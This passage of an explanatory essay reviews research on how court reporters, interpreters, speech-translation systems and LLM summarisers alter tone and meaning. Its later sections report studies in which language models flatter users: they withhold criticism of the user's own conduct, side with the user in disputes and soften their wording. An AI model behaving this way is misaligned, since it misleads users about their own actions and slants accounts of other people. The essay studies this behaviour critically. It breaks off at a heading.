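People also make mistakes when they relay speech, even when their job is to produce an exact record. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested how accurately court reporters in Philadelphia transcribe AAE. According to Jones and Kalbfeld's blog post of the same name, nine AAE speakers recorded sentences taken from real speech, and 27 working court reporters, a third of the city's official pool, each heard 83 of them. Each sentence played twice before the reporters transcribed it and paraphrased it in "classroom English".

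The reporters needed 95% accuracy to be certified, but they got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences right. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what happened, or when or where. "He don't be in that neighborhood", which means he isn't usually there, became "We going to be in this neighborhood". One reporter mistook the "been" in "been got home", which means "got home a long time ago", for the name Ben. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones. The reporters' paraphrases were less accurate than their transcriptions, with either 23% or 33% correct (the blog post gives figures that imply both).

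Two associations of court reporters objected, in The JCR's *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019), that the test used taped phrases instead of live testimony, and that reporters don't paraphrase in their jobs. The second objection is a good reason not to judge reporters' work by the paraphrases, though the paraphrases still show how little the reporters tested understood. The first objection is weaker because those reporters said that the audio was better than in court and that they had plenty of time, though isolated sentences do lack the context of a trial.

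Recognisers have a similar problem with AAE. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, compared private transcription services and found that both people and AI made more mistakes on Black English than on Standard American English. The mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that could matter legally. Some of the patterns in machine transcripts probably come from human ones. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, compared four human and two machine transcripts of ten hours of AAE, and concluded that a recogniser's output depends on the choices of the transcribers whose work it was trained on. If those transcribers wrote "he is working" for "he working", the recogniser may do the same.

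Court interpreters can get the facts right and still change a witness's register. For example, a witness may answer "No" in Spanish and the interpreter may say "No, sir". Berk-Seligson (2002), in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, studied how listeners react to witnesses whose Spanish testimony is interpreted into English. According to Open University course material on research of this kind, interpreters' choices affected how mock jurors judged witnesses. The jurors thought better of witnesses who said "sir" or "ma'am" in the English version, and of witnesses whose interpreters made their testimony more formal. They generally found witnesses less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter used the passive voice.

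Even the timing of the interpretation can affect credibility. In *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments*, Sandra Hale and colleagues staged a trial for 447 mock jurors in Australia. The accused testified in English, in Spanish through an interpreter who waited for pauses, or in Spanish through one who spoke at the same time. Overall, the jurors remembered the facts about equally well in all three versions, but they viewed the accused's evidence most favourably when the interpreter waited. But a better impression need not change the verdict. In *Well…ah…* (2000), an experiment with Hispanic jurors by Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues, guilty verdicts didn't depend on whether a prosecution witness testified in English or through an interpreter.

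Matching human performance is therefore too low a standard for machines in some settings. A recogniser that only matched the Philadelphia reporters would get two in five AAE sentences wrong, and a translation tool that matched the interpreters would make blunt witnesses sound polite. A fair test of whether a machine is an improvement would give it and trained people the same recordings, score each dialect separately, and count errors that change the meaning separately from missing "uhs". For court records, the machine should also have to reach the promised 95% accuracy for AAE speakers as well as for lawyers. The Philadelphia researchers want certification to test reporters on the dialect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), and courts could require the same of recognisers.

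### Carrying emotion into another language

A system that transcribes speech, translates the text and then synthesises new speech loses the speaker's voice at the first step. Direct speech-to-speech translation tries to avoid this by converting the speech into units that represent sound as well as words, so the speaker's pitch and pace can influence the translated voice.

*STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 32.6 hours of Chinese and English speech from dramas, audiobooks, interviews and other sources. There is rarely a recording of how a translation should sound, so one model described the voice in each recording and another condensed the description into an emotion and a speaking style. A judge model then compared the source with the translation and scored the match from 1 to 5. For emotion, the comparison covered the kind, the intensity and the speaker's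 attitude. A separate detector listed laughter, crying, breathing and similar sounds.

These are the results for Chinese into English. BLEU measures how closely the words match a reference translation, from 0 to 100:

| System | Type | BLEU | Emotion | Speaking style | Laughter and other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Stage | Chain | 38.2 | 1.73 | 3.92 | 2.25 |
| Two-Stage | Chain | 41.6 | 1.68 | 3.93 | 2.31 |
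| UniSS | Direct | 28.6 | 3.61 | 4.36 | 1.31 |
| SeamlessExpressive | Direct | 17.8 | 3.10 | 4.27 | 1.29 |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | Direct | 26.0 | 3.34 | 4.41 | 1.25 |
| Step-Audio 2 | Direct | 30.8 | 3.57 | 4.39 | 1.58 |

The chains translated the words best but conveyed emotion worst. Results from English into Chinese were similar, and UniSS had the highest emotion score of all, 3.82. Giving the chains' synthesiser a written instruction about the speaker's emotion made almost no difference. Both chains use the same synthesiser, though, so a better one might follow such instructions and narrow the gap.

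The chains did better on laughter because they pass it along as a text marker, such as "[Laughter]". Anger is harder to mark this way because it runs through a whole sentence and varies in strength. A score of 2.31 out of 5 still means that much of the laughter and breathing disappeared or came out wrong.

The chains also copied the identity of the speaker's voice more closely than the direct systems did. A listener might therefore hear what sounds like the tenant herself, but in a mood that isn't hers. That could mislead the listener more than a stranger's voice, which would make it obvious that the tenant wasn't the one speaking.

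The emotion scores seem reasonably trustworthy as averages. Their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.52, compared with 0.58 between human raters. When a model judged the two recordings directly, without written descriptions, the correlation was 0.04. But Cheng and colleagues excluded recordings when human raters disagreed too much, so the method may do worse on ambiguous voices like the tenant's flat "I'm fine".

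Emphasis should be tested separately from emotion, because it can change the point of a sentence without changing its emotion. "I didn't ask for a *new* heater" means that a repair would do, while "*I* didn't ask for a new heater" means that somebody else asked. *StressTransfer* (2025) scores whether a translation puts the emphasis on the right words. A system that detects the stressed words in the source and gives them to a small language model scored 72.9, compared with 47.4 for GPT-4o working from the speech. These scores cover only the translated text, and a synthesiser still has to stress the marked words. *Evaluating and Preserving Lexical Stress in English-to-Chinese Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) uses a synthesiser with controllable stress for this step, and reports better transfer of emphasis without a loss of translation quality.

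### Calming an angry caller

Some products change a speaker's tone deliberately. In February 2026, the Japanese company SoftBank launched SoftVoice to protect call-centre staff from abusive customers by making angry callers sound calmer. According to SoftBank (2026), the software adjusts features such as pitch and intensity during the call but doesn't change the words. TechSpot describes an early version that employees could switch on once a caller became hostile.

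In SoftBank's own tests, the software lowered an index of perceived anger by more than 30%, with no measurable harm to call quality or handling time. The company doesn't explain how it calculated the index, so it's unclear whether a furious caller sounded merely irritated or only slightly less furious. Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) reports that the technology cut employees' "mental burdens" by over 30%. That is a different and more important claim, since staff could hear less anger and still find the calls exhausting.

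Neither figure measures whether staff still understand what callers want. SoftVoice would keep every word of the tenant's "Fix it today or I'm calling the city", but in a calm voice the threat could sound like an idle remark, and the clerk might put her lower on the list. Handling times wouldn't show this, because a clerk can deal with a call quickly and still misjudge its urgency. A SoftBank official told the same outlet that harassment is often hard to distinguish from a legitimate complaint, which makes it likely that the software will calm the voice in both.

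Similar technology can also make a voice more emotional. *Emotion-Aware Prefix* (2026) describes a way to change the emotion in a recording while keeping the words and the speaker's identity. The method raised the share of converted recordings that had the intended emotion from 47.5% to 91.2%. A tool like this could restore the weariness in the tenant's "I'm fine" after a synthesiser had removed it, or make her sound hysterical when she was calm.

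## Experiments on training, and on the wish to please the reader

SoftVoice makes angry callers sound calmer because SoftBank designed it to. Developers don't seem to design rewriting tools to flatten people's messages, yet GPT-4 flattened tweets even when prompted to keep their sentiment. The cause could be the way developers train models, the instructions that companies add to their apps, or a tendency to please whoever is asking. If models tend to please whoever is asking, the tenant and her landlord could get different summaries of the same complaint from the same tool.

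### Four possible causes

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns from example requests with good answers. Preference training usually comes after that. The company that runs an app may also add hidden instructions, for example to be warm and polite. Each possible cause of a shift in tone predicts something different:

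| Possible cause | When the shift should appear | How it should vary with the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of texts the model learned from | After pretraining or supervised fine-tuning | Not at all |
| Preference training | Between supervised fine-tuning and the finished model | Not at all, unless the training rewarded pleasing the user |
| Instructions to be polite | Only while the instructions are in place | Not at all, within one app |
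| Sycophancy | At whatever stage the model learned it | Milder criticism of the user than of other people |

These causes can overlap, since a model has to learn sycophancy from something.

Some of the shift seems to be toward the same style for everybody. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports that models rewriting people's emails made them more formal and more empathetic, and that the emails furthest from that style changed the most. This fits the earlier explanation for the tweets and essays, that a model pulls every text toward its usual style, but it doesn't show which stage of training produced that style.

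Instructions to be polite can't explain much of what happened in the rewriting experiments, because the prompts didn't include any. Such instructions may matter more in consumer apps. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares these apps with the APIs that developers use to access models directly, and notes that companies commonly tune the apps for warmth and rapport. If the underlying model is the same, any difference between app and API must come from the instructions or settings around it.

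### Summaries before and after preference training

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of preference training in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. They used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles that a classifier rated as clearly positive or negative. They used a translation model to produce versions of these sources in other languages, for eight languages in all. According to a companion paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), they first fine-tuned the models on reference summaries, then applied preference training with either RLHF or DPO.

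In RLHF, the model learns to maximise

average of [reward(source, summary)] − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The reward is the score from the model of people's preferences. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, which here is the one after supervised fine-tuning:

KL = average of log[P_trained(summary | source) / P_start(summary | source)]

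The average is over summaries that the trained model writes. KL is 0 if both models give every summary the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily to penalise that divergence. Without the penalty, a model can learn to write odd text that happens to score well.

Krasitskii and colleagues report that RLHF reduced the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores by 30% to 40%, and DPO by 25% to 30%, but their table gives wider ranges. The starting model's variance was 0.210. RLHF lowered it to 0.184, 0.121 or 0.073, depending on β, a fall of 12%, 42% or 65%. DPO lowered it to between 0.141 and 0.168, a fall of 20% to 33%.

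Flattening looks more severe when measured by variance than by standard deviation, because variance squares each score's distance from the mean. A 42% fall in variance is a 24% fall in standard deviation. If every score moved toward neutral by the same proportion, a summary that would have scored −2 would now score about −1.5.

### The penalty should have preserved the tone

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the flattening to the penalty, arguing that it discourages rare and risky words, which often carry emotion. But the penalty is for moving away from the starting model, whose summaries had the most varied sentiment of all.

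*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the exact solution to the objective:

P_best(summary) = P_start(summary) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is very large, reward / β is close to 0 and the exponential is close to 1, so the best model is close to the starting model. When β is small, even slight differences in reward change the probabilities a lot.

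Suppose the starting model summarises a complaint angrily half the time and calmly half the time, and the calm summary earns 0.1 more reward. Score the angry summary −1 and the calm one 0. The table compares the result of ideal training in this example with what the experiment found:

| Penalty β | Example: angry summaries | Example: variance | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.250 | 0.210 |
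| 0.20 | 38% | 0.235 | 0.073 |
| 0.10 | 27% | 0.197 | 0.121 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 0.105 | 0.184 |

In the experiment, the strongest penalty left the variance furthest from its starting value. This is the opposite of what happens in the example, where the reward removes the anger and the penalty preserves it.

Other experiments are consistent with the theory. *RAFT* (2023) reports that a larger penalty kept a language model closer to its starting point and lowered the reward it achieved, while measures of the diversity of its text hardly changed. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that, in mathematics training, a strong penalty kept the model too close to the base model to improve much. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the narrowing of a model's range of outputs comes from maximising reward, and that the penalty works against it.

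The reported pattern isn't strictly impossible. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that practical training methods only approximate the ideal objective. A stronger penalty also limits how far the model moves overall, but not how far every statistic moves, so variance could fall for a while before returning to 0.210. But the summaries' word overlap with the reference summaries also moved further from its starting value of 35.8 as β rose, to 36.2, 36.8 and 37.1. DPO has no separate penalty term, but its β has the same effect, and both measures also moved further from their starting values as it rose.

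A mix-up in the labels would explain the RLHF figures. Swapping the results for β = 0.05 and β = 0.20 would make the variance rise from 0.073 to 0.121 to 0.184 as the penalty grows, as the theory predicts. This is only a guess, and the DPO results would need to have been mislabelled in the same way. Repeating the training with a very large β would be a better check, because the variance should then be almost exactly 0.210.

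Krasitskii and colleagues have a second argument for blaming the penalty. They tried to trace how much each part of the objective pushed the probability of emotional words up or down, and they report that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the downward push. The figures behind this are:

| Part of the objective | Upward share | Downward share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 42% | 58% |
| Penalty | 18% | 82% |
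| Clipping, which limits the size of each update | 25% | 75% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so 82% of the penalty's own effect was downward. The penalty's share of the total downward push is a different figure, which would be 38% if all three parts had effects of equal size.

The printed formula for these scores also has a problem. It depends on how the penalty changes with each word's log-probability. The penalty is defined as the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so that rate of change is 1 for every word, and "furious" and "table" would get the same score. The researchers' code may calculate something more sensible.

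The companion paper does give the penalty's share of the total, which is 62%. It also reports that the reward pushed emotional words up, with scores of 0.42 for positive words and 0.40 for negative ones, while the penalty pushed them down, with scores of −0.31 and −0.34. A penalty should have this effect if the reward is making the model more emotional than it was at the start. It would limit the increase, but it wouldn't make the summaries calmer than the starting model's.

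### Eight languages and a proposed repair

Krasitskii and colleagues also say that preference training suppresses sentiment most in languages with rich word endings, such as Finnish and Hungarian. But after RLHF, English had the lowest variance of the eight languages, at 0.121, compared with 0.163 for Finnish, 0.175 for Hungarian and 0.187 for Arabic. These figures could still fit the claim if the other languages started much higher, but the paper gives no starting values by language. If English started at 0.210, it lost 42%, and Hungarian would have to have started above 0.30 to lose a larger share.

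The companion paper has better support for the claim. From source to summary, variance fell by 25% in English (0.72 to 0.54), 34% in Arabic, 36% in Finnish and 37.5% in Hungarian. But these figures compare the summaries with the original texts, not with summaries by the starting model, so they include any loss from shortening. Choosing sources with clear sentiment also makes regression to the mean likely, and a less reliable classifier for Hungarian would make the fall look larger there. The researchers warn that machine translation may have changed how strong the sentiment was.

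The two papers' scales for variance are also hard to reconcile. The companion paper defines variance as the spread of scores within a text, while the other paper defines it as the spread across the dataset, which could explain why their scales differ. But it doesn't explain why the companion paper gives RLHF in English a variance of 0.54 in one table and elsewhere gives 0.121 for RLHF.

To repair the flattening, Krasitskii and colleagues weakened the penalty for words that carry sentiment:

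penalty for a word = β × (1 − γ × s) × KL for that word

Here s is 1 for a sentiment word and 0 for any other word, so γ = 0.5 halves the penalty on sentiment words. They call this sentiment-aware regularisation and say it reduces the drift by 18.2% with γ = 0.3 and 21.7% with γ = 0.5.

The paper's table implies a larger recovery than the percentages it reports. Standard RLHF reduced the variance from 0.210 to 0.121, a loss of 0.089. The new method raised it to 0.158 or 0.167, which recovers 42% or 52% of the loss. The reported percentages are close to, but not exactly, the recovered amount divided by the starting variance (17.6% and 21.9%).

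But it's doubtful that singling out sentiment words achieved anything. Standard RLHF used β = 0.10 in this comparison, so γ = 0.5 lowers the penalty to 0.05 for sentiment words only. According to the same paper, lowering it to 0.05 for every word gave a variance of 0.184, which is closer to the starting value than 0.167. The overlap with the reference summaries was nearly the same, 36.2 against 36.3. Going by these figures, a developer could skip the list of sentiment words and use a smaller β, although according to the theory a smaller β should make the flattening worse.

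More variance doesn't guarantee a more faithful summary, but on the paper's other measure, the sentiment of the summaries was closer to that of the sources with γ = 0.5 than with standard RLHF. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between source and summary sentiment rose from 0.082 to 0.145 with standard RLHF and fell back to 0.105 with γ = 0.5.

### Preference training probably does flatten summaries

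The finding that summaries became more neutral is better supported than the explanation for it. Variance fell with both training methods and at every β. The summaries compared came from the same models before and after preference training, so the need to shorten and regression to the mean cannot easily explain the drop.

Three human raters also noticed the difference when they judged 50 pairs of summaries. On average, they scored the starting model's summaries 3.4 for expressiveness, those from RLHF 2.1 and those from the repaired method 2.9. The raters agreed fairly well (0.62 out of a possible 1). The sample is small, but the 1.3-point gap between the starting model and RLHF is large, and it doesn't depend on a sentiment classifier.

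The reward is the more likely cause. Raters who compare two summaries of a Reddit post may prefer the calmer one because it seems more professional, and the reward model would learn this preference. Reward models may also favour Standard American English. Length is another possible cause. The researchers capped summaries at 128 tokens but didn't otherwise control length, and if preference training led the models to include more facts, those would dilute the emotion. Scoring the preferred and rejected summaries in the training data for sentiment would show whether raters favoured neutral ones.

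### Sycophancy appears before preference training

Researchers have usually blamed preference training for sycophancy as well, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. One of their tests was *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark of *social sycophancy*, which is excessive care for a user's self-image. Its questions ask for personal advice, and a judge model checks whether the answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's account without challenge. The average shares of sycophantic answers were:

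| Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came with supervised fine-tuning. Validation and indirectness rose sharply at that stage, whereas the pretrained models already tended to accept the user's account. Across this and two other benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

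The test may explain part of the jump. The pretrained models hadn't yet learned to hold a conversation, so they received the questions in a different format, and filtering didn't remove all of their incoherent answers. Preference training may also have had an indirect effect, because other companies' models wrote much of the fine-tuning data and had been through preference training themselves.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning and tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". The direction may pick up cheerfulness as well as sycophancy. Even so, a model trained on a lot of cheerful text could plausibly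 make the text it rewrites more cheerful.

This seems to conflict with the summaries, which became more neutral after supervised fine-tuning. But Krasitskii and colleagues fine-tuned their models on reference summaries for a single task, so the models had less chance to learn an assistant's manner at that stage. One study also measures how a model gives advice and the other how it summarises someone else's words, so a model that validates its user's feelings may still write flat summaries of other people's.

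### Models criticise users less than strangers

If training has made models more likely to give answers that please the reader, their criticism should depend on whose behaviour they are judging. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports an early experiment in which assistants gave feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

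Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested the same idea with personal stories. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models received each post in two forms, once with a prompt asking for comments on the actions of "the narrator" and once simply as the user's message. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each response implied that the poster had acted wrongly.

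In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, says nothing to the court and pushes the other jurors toward a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when the juror was "the narrator", but when the juror was the user, it said that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

Overall, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical judgements when the story was the user's own. The reverse was rare, with Llama turning 4.0% of its favourable judgements into critical ones and Claude turning none. Random variation would have changed judgements more evenly in both directions.

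The gap probably overstates sycophancy, because only the third-party prompt asked for comments on what the person did. A friend who hears a story may also keep her opinion to herself unless asked. A better comparison would add "What do you think of what I did?" to the user's version.

The user's mood also mattered. When the model's instructions mentioned that the user had been lonely lately, the share of withheld criticism rose by 12.9 percentage points on average. Distress raised it by 10.3 points, and even joy by 7.8. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 400 unpopular opinions, and the models often avoided taking a position instead of agreeing. They might restate the opinion, comment on a harmless part of it, or reassure the user that the feelings were valid. Their wording also became softer, with more hedges in 35 of 49 combinations of model and mood.

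*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) avoided the problem of unequal prompts. It used 60 disputes over things like shared housing, loans and inheritance, and every prompt contained both sides' accounts in full. Only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, and the model had to answer "You" or "Them".

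Both models tested favoured the user. For GPT-4.1, being the user raised a party's log-odds of winning by 9.3 on average, enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against into more than 100 to 1 in favour. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B shifted by 16.1 and leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes. The format may exaggerate this effect, since a habit of answering "You" would produce the same result as taking the user's side.

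When the prompt told GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favour, the model became biased against the user, by 5.9. Christian and Mazor had more success when they replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels like "Person D's side", got an answer to that version, and showed this blind answer to the model before it replied to the user. The models usually adopted the blind answer, but a little more often when it favoured the user.

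### Does a summary change with who asks for it?

All of these experiments measure the model's own opinion, but a summary is meant to report what other people said. A model could side with the landlord in a dispute and still report accurately that the tenant is furious. No published experiment seems to have measured whether the tone of a neutral summary of a dispute or a critical review changes when the request is the same and only the person asking is different.

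In the closest experiment, *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court for a judge, a prosecutor, an attorney or no specified reader. Summaries for attorneys left out more of the facts. Three people with Swiss legal training checked a small sample, including five criminal cases. They judged all of o1's summaries for defence attorneys to be favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of those for prosecutors.

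Cho and colleagues asked for this in their prompts, so it isn't sycophancy. They told the defence attorney's model to summarise the arguments that supported the client and refute likely counterarguments, and they told the judge's and prosecutor's models to be impartial or balanced. The automatic measure of bias also gave a much less clear result than the human judgements. This measure is the share of favourable facts in a summary minus the share of unfavourable ones. From the defence's point of view, it was 1 to 4 percentage points in summaries for defence attorneys and almost 5 in summaries for no particular reader. Cho and colleagues didn't measure tone.

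They warn that models may start to tailor summaries without being told to, by inferring a user's role from earlier conversations. A landlord's software would usually have information that its user manages the building, but not about what the manager thinks of a particular tenant. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates these two kinds of information. A model given only someone's identity has to infer what such a person would want to hear, and may rely on a stereotype.

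Other work makes it plausible that sycophancy affects relayed messages:

- In simulated legal consultations, *DLawBench* (2026) found that models' memos sometimes adopted the client's version of events without checking it. A colleague who read only the memo could mistake the client's claims for established facts.
- *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that a sycophantic model mentioned the other person in a conflict less often than a non-sycophantic one did. A summary with the same habit could leave out the other person's anger altogether.
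- *Recalling Too Well* (2026) concerns assistants that keep notes on past conversations. The usual ways of extracting notes made the assistants more sycophantic. Summaries that kept the assistant's own position as well as the user's led to less sycophancy than any of the standard systems, at a similar length.

There is also evidence that summaries become milder even when the reader has no personal stake in the text. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports less negative emotion in browsers' summaries of news articles than in the articles themselves, and most news articles aren't about the person reading them. If sycophancy affects summaries, it probably adds to a softening that occurs for every reader.

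A model may also treat the "I" in a complaint as its user. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreted ambiguous social situations and sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person versions, compared with 7 of 36 third-person ones. That difference could be chance, but if it's real, a manager who pastes in the tenant's message without comment might get a summary that favours the tenant.

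A direct test could reuse the design of the 60 disputes. A researcher would ask a model for a neutral summary of the tenant's and the landlord's accounts, adding "I'm the tenant", "I'm the landlord" or "I'm not involved" to the request. Raters who didn't know which sentence the model had received would score how angry, reasonable and demanding each party sounded. If all three summaries were equally mild, the cause would be training or the need to shorten. If the tenant sounded reasonable in her own summary and hysterical in the landlord's, the cause would be sycophancy.

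The researcher could have a restaurant's owner, a rival and a customer each request a summary of the same bad review. The prediction is less obvious here, because the owner might want to be spared the insults or might want to know exactly what went wrong. Sycophancy depends on the model's learned predictions of what its user wants, so it would be useful to test owners who ask for an unsoftened summary separately from those who state no preference.

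## Audits of summaries in products and public services

An *audit* tests a finished product. The auditor uses it as a customer would, on ordinary material, and compares the output with the source. A housing office that wants summaries of its complaints usually buys a product from a company that has already picked a model, written hidden instructions and decided how long a summary should be. A researcher testing a model in a laboratory can choose the prompt and cap the length of the summary, changing one at a time.

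That makes an audit better evidence of what people read, but worse evidence of why the summaries read that way. If one product removes more anger than another, the auditor can't tell whether the model, the instructions or the summary's length is responsible. The company may also change all three soon after the audit.

### What browsers do to the news

The most thorough audit of tone, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, examined summaries of political news. Researchers opened 13,777 articles in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and requested each browser's default summary. The articles came from 15 US outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. The researchers collected the 41,331 summaries in February and March 2026.

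A classifier trained on news posts labelled each article and summary as negative or not, and GPT-5.2 rated anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. Averaged over the three browsers, the results were:

| | Articles that had it | Reduced in summary | Articles without it | Added in summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 6,759 | 34.8% | 7,018 | 8.8% |
| Anger | 8,198 | 56.1% | 5,579 | 2.3% |
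| Fear | 10,693 | 21.2% | 3,084 | 11.7% |

The paper's introduction describes all the reduced cases as "neutral summaries", but some only went from strong to moderate. Its label counts imply that about 49% of the angry articles lost all their anger and another 7% lost only some. For fear, the shares are about 13% and 8%. Strong anger appeared in 791 articles, but in only 249 of Comet's summaries, 118 of Chrome's and 37 of Edge's.

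It's unclear whether this anger was the writers' own or came from people they quoted. The prompt for political bias told GPT-5.2 to ignore the views of people whom the reporter merely quoted, but the prompt for anger had no such instruction. A summary would therefore count as losing anger if it said only that a furious senator quoted in the article "criticised" a bill, or if it left out a columnist's own rage.

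The summaries were also more impersonal. Among articles with a personal tone, 72.7% had less personal summaries, and 78.0% of the most vividly written articles had duller summaries.

### Could noisy labels or unequal groups explain it?

Suppose every summary kept its article's tone perfectly, and the classifiers made the same kinds of mistakes on articles and summaries. Sometimes they would find anger in the article and miss it in the summary, and equally often the reverse. The *number* of articles that seemed to lose anger would then match the number that seemed to gain it, however unequal the two groups were. The audit's figures imply these numbers for an average browser:

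| | Lost it entirely | Gained it | Most that random errors could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 2,350 | 620 | 26% of the losses |
| Anger | 4,010 | 130 | 3% of the losses |
| Fear | 1,430 | 360 | 25% of the losses |

So random errors can't account for the pattern. Only the percentages for fear are misleading because of unequal group sizes. Four times as many articles lost all their fear as gained some, even though the rates were similar, at about 13% of fearful articles and about 12% of the others. The counts differ because more than three times as many articles had fear to begin with as didn't.

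A classifier that handles summaries differently from articles would be a bigger problem. The researchers compared the automatic labels with one person's labels for 25 articles and 75 summaries. The labels agreed for 85% of the texts on negativity, 80% on anger and 74% on fear. Two people's labels agreed with each other for 88% on anger and 83% on fear. The paper doesn't give these figures separately for articles and summaries.

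If the browsers had removed no anger at all, GPT-5.2 would have to have missed it in about 47% of the angry summaries. At that rate, we would expect about 21 missed cases in a validation sample of this size. The sample had 20 disagreements of all kinds, so nearly all of them would have to be missed anger in summaries. That is unlikely, but a sample of 100 texts can rule out little.

A more serious limitation is that the audit did not compare these summaries with ones written by people. Longer articles were more likely to lose anger and fear, which suggests that shortening is part of the cause, though length made no clear difference to negativity. The audit gives good evidence that the summaries are calmer than the original articles, but not that they are calmer than summaries a person would have written.

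### Differences between browsers and parties

All three browsers summarised the same articles, so differences between them must come from the products. These are the shares of articles whose summaries were less emotional or closer to neutral:

| Articles that were | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 36% | 37% | 31% |
| Angry | 73% | 53% | 42% |
| Fearful | 27% | 20% | 17% |
| Left-leaning | 34% | 30% | 21% |
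| Right-leaning | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% |

Edge removed anger and neutralised right-leaning articles more than the other browsers did. But every browser was more likely to drop praise of Republicans than criticism of them.

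The researchers read 20 of the articles with their summaries and concluded that the articles may be the reason. Praise often comes through framing or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, whereas criticism is often the article's main content. They also noticed that attacks on Democrats tended to be a side theme in articles that praised Republicans. Some 27% of the articles hostile to Democrats were also favourable to Republicans, while 14% of those hostile to Republicans were favourable to Democrats.

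This explains some of the results better than others. If praise is generally easier to lose than criticism, praise of Democrats should have disappeared more often than criticism of them, but on average the two disappeared almost equally often (34.9% and 33.3%). The explanation also can't account for the results from Edge, which summarised the same articles as the other two. Edge usually introduces its summary as "clear, concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. The researchers accept that Edge may really be biased here. An audit can't establish whether the model or Microsoft's instructions are responsible.

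There were 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and 835 favourable to them, so the browsers neutralised far more hostile articles than favourable ones, even though they neutralised hostile articles at a lower rate. A reader of Edge's summaries would therefore see less criticism of Republicans than a reader of the articles, but the ratio of hostile to favourable pieces would rise from about 5 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

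### When the summary is more negative than the article

To find out why some summaries became more negative, the researchers read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries by all three browsers did, and 159 neutral articles whose three summaries were all negative. The browsers had mostly kept the criticism or threat and dropped the hedges and context around it, rather than inventing anything. For example, a 20-paragraph MSNBC article covered a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks", with arithmetic and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened by saying bluntly that the checks would almost certainly not happen.

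In another case, the summaries changed only the order. The article began with the news that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started, while the summaries began with the fire breaking out.

These cases support the earlier suggestion that some summaries of NPR and CNN interviews became negative because condensing a piece about a grim subject leaves little besides that subject. But some of the 229 may not be real increases. If GPT-5.2 wrongly rated a frightening article as having no fear, accurate summaries in all three browsers would seem to add fear, and selecting articles on which all three agreed makes the sample more likely to include such mistakes.

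### Words attributed to the wrong person

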